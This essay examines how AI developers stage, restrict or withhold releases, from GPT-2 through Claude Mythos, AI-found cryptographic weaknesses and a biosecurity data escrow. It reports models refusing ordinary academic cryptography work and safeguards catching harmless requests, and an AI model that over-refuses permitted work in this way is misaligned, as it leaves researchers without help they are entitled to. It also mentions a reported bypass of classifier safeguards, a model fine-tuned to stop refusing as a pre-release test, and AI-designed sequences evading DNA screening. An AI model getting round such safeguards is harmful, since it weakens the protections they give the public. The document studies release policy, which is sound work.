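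Withholding the model also made it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's work. The company had claimed record scores on several standard language tests, but other researchers could not test the full model that achieved them. Partners could test it only after long contract negotiations. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models. They also worried about researchers with small budgets, who could not afford to train a similar model.

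Finally, the delay postponed benefits. People were already using the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar. GROVER's developers, whose model could both write and detect fake news, argued that releasing large models would also help defenders because the best detector of machine-written text was the model that wrote it. In OpenAI's experiments, however, a detector built from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text instead of writing it, was more accurate than one built from a GPT-2 model of similar size. OpenAI had also published samples from all four models in May, so outsiders could build detectors without the full model. This was a useful compromise, although samples from the original GPT-2 could not be used to train a detector to recognise text from every altered version.

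### The replication of August 2019

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could build their own GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people more time to discuss the consequences.

Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated the model. Connor Leahy in Munich planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown published theirs in August, partly to show that others could replicate the model. OpenAI's secrecy had kept a comparable model from the public for only about six months. OpenAI released its own full model more than two months later.

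Withholding might have failed even sooner if other groups had not cooperated. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, had decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and GROVER's developers had held back their largest versions. But once one team published such a model, the public could get it even though others had held back.

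OpenAI had trouble predicting when this would happen. Laboratories usually keep unfinished research private, so OpenAI could rarely find out how far other replication attempts had got. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended better communication between laboratories.

They also conceded that secrecy would no longer work, since OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. In November, OpenAI wrote that other developers had released larger models since August, but that it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The last two months of withholding were therefore more useful for demonstrating staged release than for protection.

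### Which releases a developer can reverse

OpenAI released the GPT-2 model at each stage as a download. If spammers had adopted the 774-million-parameter model in September, OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage, but it could not have taken back the spammers' copies.

Solaiman's 2023 scale of release options runs from fully closed to fully open. It would be more useful if it also listed what a developer can still undo at each level.

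| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | It can still choose any other level |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller or weaker versions first | It can cancel later stages, but can withdraw earlier ones only if it kept the weights |
| Use on the developer's site | Answers from the model | It can restrict or end access at any time |
| Use through a programming interface | The ability to build the model into other software | It can end access, though customers' products may stop working |
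| Download | The model weights | It cannot recall copies |
| Fully open | The weights, code and usually the training data | It cannot recall copies |

Unlike the other levels, staged release is a sequence. A developer can release downloads in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or gradually open a controlled service to more people. A controlled service is much safer when the developer is unsure about the danger, because the developer can correct a mistake.

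Shevlane calls this kind of controlled service "structured access". The developer can decide who may use the model and for what, refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse, and cut off customers. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 when it let some partners generate text from the larger models through a secure interface.

The disadvantage of structured access is that outsiders depend on the developer. It can raise the price, change the model in the middle of a study or exclude a researcher whose findings it dislikes, and scientists who need to examine the weights can't do so. If a user obtains a working attack program before the developer bans them, they keep the program. Competitors may also train their own models on a model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

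### OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July, Altman had postponed the launch to allow more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the weights before releasing them, rather than releasing a weaker version first and waiting for signs of misuse. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even then, the model did not reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy, and it generally performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model already available to the public through a controlled service. Outside experts reviewed the method.

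This test suits an irreversible release better than watching forums does, because it happens before any harm and covers skilled attackers as well as amateurs. It still depends on OpenAI's researchers being at least as good at altering the model as any future attacker. They had plenty of computing power and knew the model well, but attackers have years to invent better techniques.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

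Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at hacking. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, the company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction.

The model could find flaws in software, but Anthropic's researchers worried most about its ability to exploit them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that it could combine several flaws into a complete attack. In one case, it linked flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

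Anthropic gave a group of defenders access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The participants were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

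The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

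### From fifty organisations to the public

Anthropic widened access in several steps, with an interruption in June.

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, and Glasswing members get Claude Mythos 5 |
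| 12 June | Anthropic disables both new models after a US government order |
| Late June | Selected organisations regain Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 21 August | Anthropic adds Mythos 5 to Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. When someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems usually detect the request and pass it to an older, weaker model. They do the same with suspected attempts at distillation. The systems redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards also caught harmless requests, but it accepted this so that it could release the model sooner.

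OpenAI staged the GPT-2 release by model size, whereas Anthropic gave different groups different versions of the same model. The public could use it to write software or analyse a contract, and vetted defenders could also use it to attack their own systems. This arrangement requires structured access, because anyone with the weights could run the model without the separate systems that check requests.

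On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public, saying the safeguards were now ready. They may have been nearly finished on 2 June, since the company had worked on them for months. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outside hackers offered rewards had found no general way to bypass them. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic did not say which result had changed its assessment during that week.

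### Switching the models off

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled them for everyone to make sure it complied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but officials seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

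The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Whether or not the order was justified, it showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model almost at once, even from hundreds of millions of people. It also showed the risk to customers, who had no say in the decision and lost a tool they might have relied on.

Mythos remained restricted after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use the newest version, while the public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic also offers limited access through Claude Security. Because this product is built for scanning code, customers can receive the model's findings without getting unrestricted use of Mythos.

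### How strong the evidence was

When OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-2 in February 2019, its evidence of danger was a set of fluent samples and a list of plausible abuses. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had working attacks on real software, and the software's maintainers had confirmed and fixed some of the flaws. Outsiders could therefore check part of Anthropic's claim about the danger before deciding whether the restriction made sense.

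Independent tests mostly supported Anthropic's claims. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" from earlier ones, with the largest improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared results from about fifteen hacking tests and found a major advance in exploiting known flaws. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported in April that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

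That limit is a weak argument for an immediate public release. Many hospitals and small companies don't have well-defended networks, and a criminal could have used the model alongside human hackers. Anthropic had a much stronger case for withholding Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

### What the delays achieved

During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI learned more about how readers reacted to the model's text and how hard that text was to detect, but the public was not much better protected by the end. Anthropic's partners could use their early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix the software flaws that made the model dangerous.

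They made less progress with open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it gave the following figures for 22 May:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Estimates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
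| Of those checked, confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without a full human check, at the maintainers' request.)

So maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Many of the flaws were probably still unrepaired, so the public depended on Fable's safeguards to stop attackers from using the same model to find them.

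A longer delay would have helped only if the maintainers had enough people to do the repairs. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. The fund would have been more useful in April, when the head start began. A developer planning a similar release should estimate how many flaws defenders can fix each week, and pay for more help before reporting thousands of flaws.

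The order of access also matters. Most of the named launch partners were large technology companies with their own security staff. It made sense to include them early because their products protect billions of people. But power, water and healthcare organisations mostly had to wait until June, when rivals were two months closer to building a similar model.

### How quickly rivals caught up

Students could replicate GPT-2 within months. Far fewer groups have the money and skill to build something like Mythos Preview, but those that do are moving quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By the end of that month, the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Officials evidently thought that Anthropic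 was no longer the only company with a model worth restricting, though the request doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's cheaper models also gained these skills. Claude Opus 5.5, from the class below Mythos, scored 67.6% on one of the company's hacking tests without its safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, had scored 61.7%. Restricting one model therefore becomes less useful within months unless the developer also controls what its successors and cheaper models can do.

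Anthropic can apply such controls only to its own models. Gokaslan and Cohen made OpenAI's restriction largely pointless by publishing a single model, and a competitor could do the same to Anthropic's restrictions by releasing the weights of a Mythos-class model. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but releasing the weights of a model like Mythos would make every flaw that defenders had not yet repaired easier to exploit, and nobody could withdraw the model.

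## Warning those at risk while withholding the method

People who find a flaw in software usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They first report the flaw privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the program, with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and give them a fixed time to release a repair. Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, has long allowed 90 days. After that, the finder publishes the details, so that users learn why they need the repair and other researchers can look for similar mistakes. Without a deadline, a maintainer who expected no publicity could put off the work for years.

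The public can get a partial warning earlier. In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the 90-day deadline would expire, while keeping the flaw itself secret.

This practice suits a case like Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed in 2014. OpenSSL was then the most popular encryption software, and the flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, as Soghoian (2026) recalled in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The mistake was in the program, so the maintainers could correct it and websites could install the new version.

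### When no vendor can repair the flaw

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to reverse. One method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding two huge prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs shorter keys. For many such methods, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve the underlying problem, but nobody knows for certain how hard that problem is, as Hurst (2026) explained in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that because public-key encryption rests on such uncertain assumptions, AI might break it.

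A researcher who finds a shortcut for breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography has no single company to warn. Thousands of companies have built these published methods into their products, and a secret shared with all of them would soon leak. Telling only the largest companies would protect their customers but leave everyone else exposed.

There is also no patch, so organisations have to switch to an algorithm that uses different mathematics. The switch protects a connection only when both ends have made it. Some equipment can't switch at all. Many devices use a built-in cryptographic check to confirm that their basic software is genuine, and the US National Security Agency warned that owners may have to replace the hardware (NSA (2026)).

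Even a complete switch can't protect old messages, because attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once they have a method. A one-time login code will be worthless by then, but a patient's medical records may still be sensitive.

Defenders at least know what to switch to. Since 2024, NIST, the agency that sets US civilian standards, has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. These algorithms don't rely on the mathematics behind RSA and elliptic curves, so a new shortcut for breaking those systems would not necessarily affect them. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 required the most important systems to use the new algorithms for keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching.

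### Two attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in full on 28 July 2026. HAWK was a candidate for a US digital signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so publishing the attack could help the designers of other schemes without endangering anyone.

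The company's next results were harder to handle. On 30 November, it published papers on structured lattices, a type of mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, which companies have begun to use. Before publication, it showed the results to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. The group had just formed amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption, as Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

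*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the reviewers noted the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Full publication was therefore reasonable even though people were already using the standards. Anthropic acknowledged that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Other mathematicians can now try to improve the attack or show that it cannot be developed further.

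### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle the government's most sensitive information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but named neither the companies nor the algorithms. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (NSA (2026)). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, backed the call the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto (2026)).

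NIST followed on 3 December with a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring the older standards. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to a news report collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked leading AI laboratories to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by a University of Michigan cryptographer, includes the report in a timeline of the dispute.

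Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs. Their statement did not mention a request to pause. It cited an argument against slowing legitimate research and described testing models for cryptographic skill as good practice.

Reports suggested that some research had still stopped. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reported that, according to a Reuters source, Google had largely halted its cryptography research in November and Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. The Information had reported that OpenAI halted work on possible breakthroughs at the NSA's request. On 8 December, the NSA denied that it wanted to slow technological progress and said it was helping the laboratories protect their research and staff from foreign spies. The two accounts could both be true, because an agency worried about theft has a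 reason to want fewer people producing sensitive research.

### What the companies told the public

The table sets out what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December and what they left out.

| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses | They are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms they affect |
| The discovery | Researchers at each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models | The methods, the models and the exact dates |
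| The danger | There is no immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost and who could carry one out |
| The replacements | The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | The evidence for this |
| Next steps | Both companies will finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner | Any date for publishing the rest |

The migration date is probably the most informative item. Both companies had planned to finish several years from now. Bringing such a project forward takes engineers away from other work, so it is better evidence that the companies take the weaknesses seriously than any written warning. The date also gives other organisations something to compare with their own plans. The US and British authorities aim to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*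 (2026), so the two companies intend to finish more than three years earlier.

Withholding the discovery dates makes sense for security, since they would help rivals estimate how soon they could make the same discoveries. But without the dates, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", or work out how long the government waited before warning the public. Axios reported that government and industry had been discussing these matters since the summer.

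### Guessing which algorithm is weak

Experts began looking for the missing algorithm within hours. In its technical advice, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some 256-bit elliptic curves, but accepted larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst disagreed because the NSA had already specified the larger versions in earlier guidance, so they would have appeared in the new advice with or without an attack.

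More hints followed. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. On 7 December, The New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. Attackers now had a good idea of where to look, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had still not named an algorithm.

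Defenders received contradictory advice. Valsorda thought RSA might be acceptable for a while, whereas Prince advised treating it as unsafe. A hospital that can't install post-quantum software this year needs to know which of them is right.

Vague warnings also cause alarm. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply that week, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. Soghoian feared a hurried worldwide upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing how computers stored dates before 2000. Rushed changes can take important systems offline.

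The warning was still useful. Without knowing the flaw, an organisation can list where it uses public-key cryptography, decide which systems matter most and replace those first. It can also buy equipment that lets it change algorithms quickly. The NSA recommended these steps, and they would be sensible even if Valsorda's guess were wrong.

### How long secrecy can help

Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked on such systems at Apple and Cloudflare, thinks that keeping the details confidential for now gives defenders time and reduces the possible harm. He accepts that other researchers may be able to reproduce the findings with existing AI. But temporary secrecy can still be worthwhile. Even if a few well-funded groups might find the method on their own, publication would give it to every capable criminal at once, long before most organisations could switch. It would also expose any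 traffic those criminals had already recorded.

Schneier disagrees, arguing that security comes from disclosure, not vagueness. He expects others to reproduce the results soon with unrestricted AI systems, and thinks somebody may already have done so. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports his view. If foreign intelligence services also have the method, secrecy mainly keeps it from the people who could assess the damage.

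With the details, independent experts could check whether an attack is practical, whether larger keys would help for a few years, and whether the new standards escape the problem. The last question matters because everybody is about to depend on those standards. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. NIST's statement did not settle the question either. Soghoian pointed out that the confidence NIST expressed seemed to concern Anthropic's published lattice papers, not the secret findings.

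Sullivan and Schneier agree that others may catch up, so the value of secrecy depends on how much defenders can finish first. Suppose the method stays secret for another six months. That would cover most of the time that Anthropic and OpenAI need to move their own systems, but only about an eighth of the time until the start of 2031:

6 months ÷ 49 months ≈ 0.12

Secrecy therefore helps a rich technology company much more than a small hospital or the owner of a power station full of old equipment. As in the earlier example of an unrepaired flaw, the head start it provides helps only the organisations that use it. Governments could make that head start more useful by paying for the slowest organisations to start preparing now.

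For the moment, Sullivan has the better argument about the method, because defenders can begin the repair without it and attackers would gain a lot from it. But Schneier has the stronger argument about naming the algorithm. Secrecy about the name began to fail within a week, and attackers would have tried the most widely used algorithms first anyway. Officially confirming the name would have helped defenders choose a stopgap without revealing how the attack works.

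### Whether to slow the research

The laboratories could also avoid dangerous findings by looking for fewer of them. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes this. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation between laboratories, security agencies and researchers, but distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself.

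Her argument is that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If American researchers stop trying, the weaknesses remain, and someone abroad may find them first. AI can also help cryptographers design stronger systems and choose keys large enough to survive future attacks. HAWK supports her case, since a few months' less research might have left a weak scheme closer to becoming a standard. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in the subject, though many cryptographers without one share her view.)

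Every new attack that researchers discover is also a secret they must protect. According to Axios, the US government worries that China could steal the research. If a laboratory has poor security, discovering an attack might help an adversary more than never looking for it. This risk is a good reason to restrict access to the most dangerous work and to delay some of it until security improves. It is a weaker reason for a general pause, which would also stop researchers from checking the replacements.

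The NSA was considering broader measures, according to Reuters. Specialists might need a security clearance for sensitive AI-assisted work, and researchers might have to submit significant findings to the agency first. The agency was also considering limits on commercial users' use of AI to search for weaknesses. On 8 December, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested reserving some dangerous AI capabilities, such as breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

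By 8 December, Anthropic had already prohibited its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The safeguards apply even to customers it has vetted for security work. The company is less strict about ordinary hacking, and lets vetted defenders use Claude Mythos to attack their own systems. Customers may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for mistakes in cryptographic code.

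Grubbs accepts the safety concerns as legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be a catastrophe for public research. Colleagues told him that AI models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He thinks the restrictions would hurt defenders first, because the models can also help engineers understand an attack, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. Large companies could probably negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers could not. He expects cryptographers to eventually move abroad or into AI companies, where they would work in secret.

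Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. Most people who use Claude never do cryptographic research, so the effect on those who do could still be large. If such research made up 0.01% of sessions, the safeguards could affect up to 60% of them. The company warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work on new cryptography, number theory and the theory of computation. A better measure would be the share of legitimate cryptographers' requests that the safeguards refuse. Anthropic could also offer vetted academics an exception, as it does for other security work.

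### The NSA's two roles

A software company that is privately told of a flaw almost always wants to fix it. The NSA's interests are more mixed, because it protects American systems and also spies on foreign ones. A flaw that endangers American banks might help the agency read another government's messages.

This is part of an old dispute. Grubbs argues that the NSA has tried at various times over the past half-century to stifle independent cryptographic research. In 1981, for example, a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the agency before publication. The requirement Reuters reported would be similar but compulsory. Grubbs fears that the agency could now win the argument "all in the name of AI safety".

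Soghoian gives other reasons for mistrust. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had put secret weaknesses into equipment and standards. After Heartbleed became public, Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the agency had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics.

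There is no public evidence that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found. Its call for a rapid migration also counts in its favour, because exploiting those weaknesses for spying would become harder as organisations switched. But the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so an agency that might benefit from silence may have influenced the timing. Outside experts could correct for this only if they knew the facts, and Soghoian understands that those who do have promised to keep them secret.

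### An outside body that holds the sensitive part

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences linked to dangerous proteins. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz and their colleagues reported in *Science* that some AI-designed sequences could pass this screening. Before publishing, they had privately told the makers of the screening tools and helped improve the tools, following the example of software security. The improved tools still missed some designs, so publishing the full data could have helped someone evade them.

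The researchers published their findings but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent nonprofit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it is. Scientists who want it must explain who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

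Microsoft also gave IBBIS money to store the material and run the reviews over the long term. Under the arrangement, material is to be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted body is to take over if IBBIS closes. Because IBBIS runs the reviews, the researchers don't decide who may check their work, and their critics can request the data through the same process as anyone else. The arrangement depends on the reviewers' good judgement, and an approved scientist could still leak what they receive.

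Something similar could meet part of Schneier's demand for independent analysis without publishing the attacks on internet cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group already has suitable experts, and it examined the lattice papers before publication. But a mathematical idea may be short enough to remember, so a confidentiality agreement protects it less well than it would a large collection of data. Governments would also object to some of the reviewers. The group's members work in Singapore, France, Germany and Switzerland as well as the United States, and many might not qualify for an American security clearance.

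Anthropic and OpenAI could start with a smaller step that needs no new institution. They could set a condition for publishing their methods, such as a given share of web traffic having moved to post-quantum cryptography, and name an outside group to confirm when it is met.

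## Telling safety reasons for secrecy from commercial ones

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells attacks on ciphers, so they have no obvious commercial motive for withholding their cryptographic methods. The motive for most secrecy in AI is less clear. A detailed account of how a company trained its best model would help a hostile group build one without safeguards, and would also help a competitor build a rival product. Keeping the account secret protects both the public and the company's profits, and the company's managers may sincerely believe in both reasons.

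Outsiders can rarely tell whether safety or commercial reasons mattered more, because only the company sees the whole record. The company also has an incentive to mention safety first, because that reason sounds better. Some secrecy serves neither purpose. For example, publishing a test result that shows a product treats one group of people unfairly would embarrass the company but give criminals and rivals little to copy.

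### Google's review of its researchers' papers

In 2020, Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she wrote with colleagues inside and outside the company, argued that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from the text they learn from, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

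Google's researchers needed internal approval before submitting a paper to a conference. A paper Gebru co-wrote got approval, but managers later told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and offered to arrange a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. In early December, Google said it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said the company had fired her.

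Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had arrived a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters replied that Google often ignored the two-week rule, and that earlier reviews had looked for confidential information, not missing references.

If they were right, Google had changed the review from a check for trade secrets, which has a commercial purpose and a clear limit, to a check for quality, which can stop almost any paper. Missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, not to withdraw it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

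Nobody at Google argued that the paper would help criminals, and it contained no secret technique, so the most likely remaining motive is protecting the company's reputation. Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", such as face analysis and the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on these topics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. Public relations staff have no special ability to judge whether a paper is dangerous, though they are good at predicting bad press. In 2021, Google promised to change its review procedures.

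### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's report on its language model GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about 100 pages. It contained test results and a long description of harmful behaviour that testers had found, but it omitted the model's size and design, the hardware, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reason.

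Companies rarely say whether safety or competition is their stronger reason for secrecy. In this case, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder and then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change.

OpenAI gave the same reason for withholding very different kinds of information, such as its training method and a list of its data sources. The training method could help a capable group build a dangerous model, so withholding it had some value for safety. The list would have been much less useful to such a group. It would have let researchers check whether the model had seen the test questions, and let writers check whether OpenAI had used their books. Keeping it secret also made it harder to sue the company. If OpenAI had given a separate reason for each item, readers could have accepted some and questioned others.

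The report promised to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value, but it set no date.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company also owned by Alphabet. When they described it in *Nature* in May 2024, they outlined the algorithm but did not publish the code, although DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's. Scientists could make a limited number of predictions a day on a website, for non-commercial work only.

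More than 1,000 people signed a protest letter arguing that scientists could not properly test or build on the results. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, and its editors defended the exception partly on biosecurity grounds. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts before the launch. But Pushmeet Kohli, its head of science research, also told the journal's reporters that the company had to avoid compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

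The limits on the website suggest that commerce mattered more than safety. Users could choose only from a short list of small molecules, so they could not test most potential new drugs, and Isomorphic hoped to make money from new drugs. A restriction designed mainly for biosecurity would more likely have targeted toxins and dangerous viruses.

Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the model weights for non-commercial use. By then, several other groups had used the published description to build similar models. DeepMind's reasons for secrecy were largely commercial, but the secrecy harmed science less than it might have because the company set a deadline and met it.

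### DeepMind's six-month embargo

Citing seven current and former research scientists, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One of the scientists said he could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. That 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the design behind almost all current language models, including those of Google's competitors.

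DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider field.

The length of an embargo for safety would depend on the paper. Six months is too long for a flaw that takes three months to fix, and too short for one that nobody can fix. A single period for everything "strategic" makes more sense as a way to keep a lead over competitors. This is a legitimate aim for a company that pays for the research, and a six-month-old result is still useful to most scientists.

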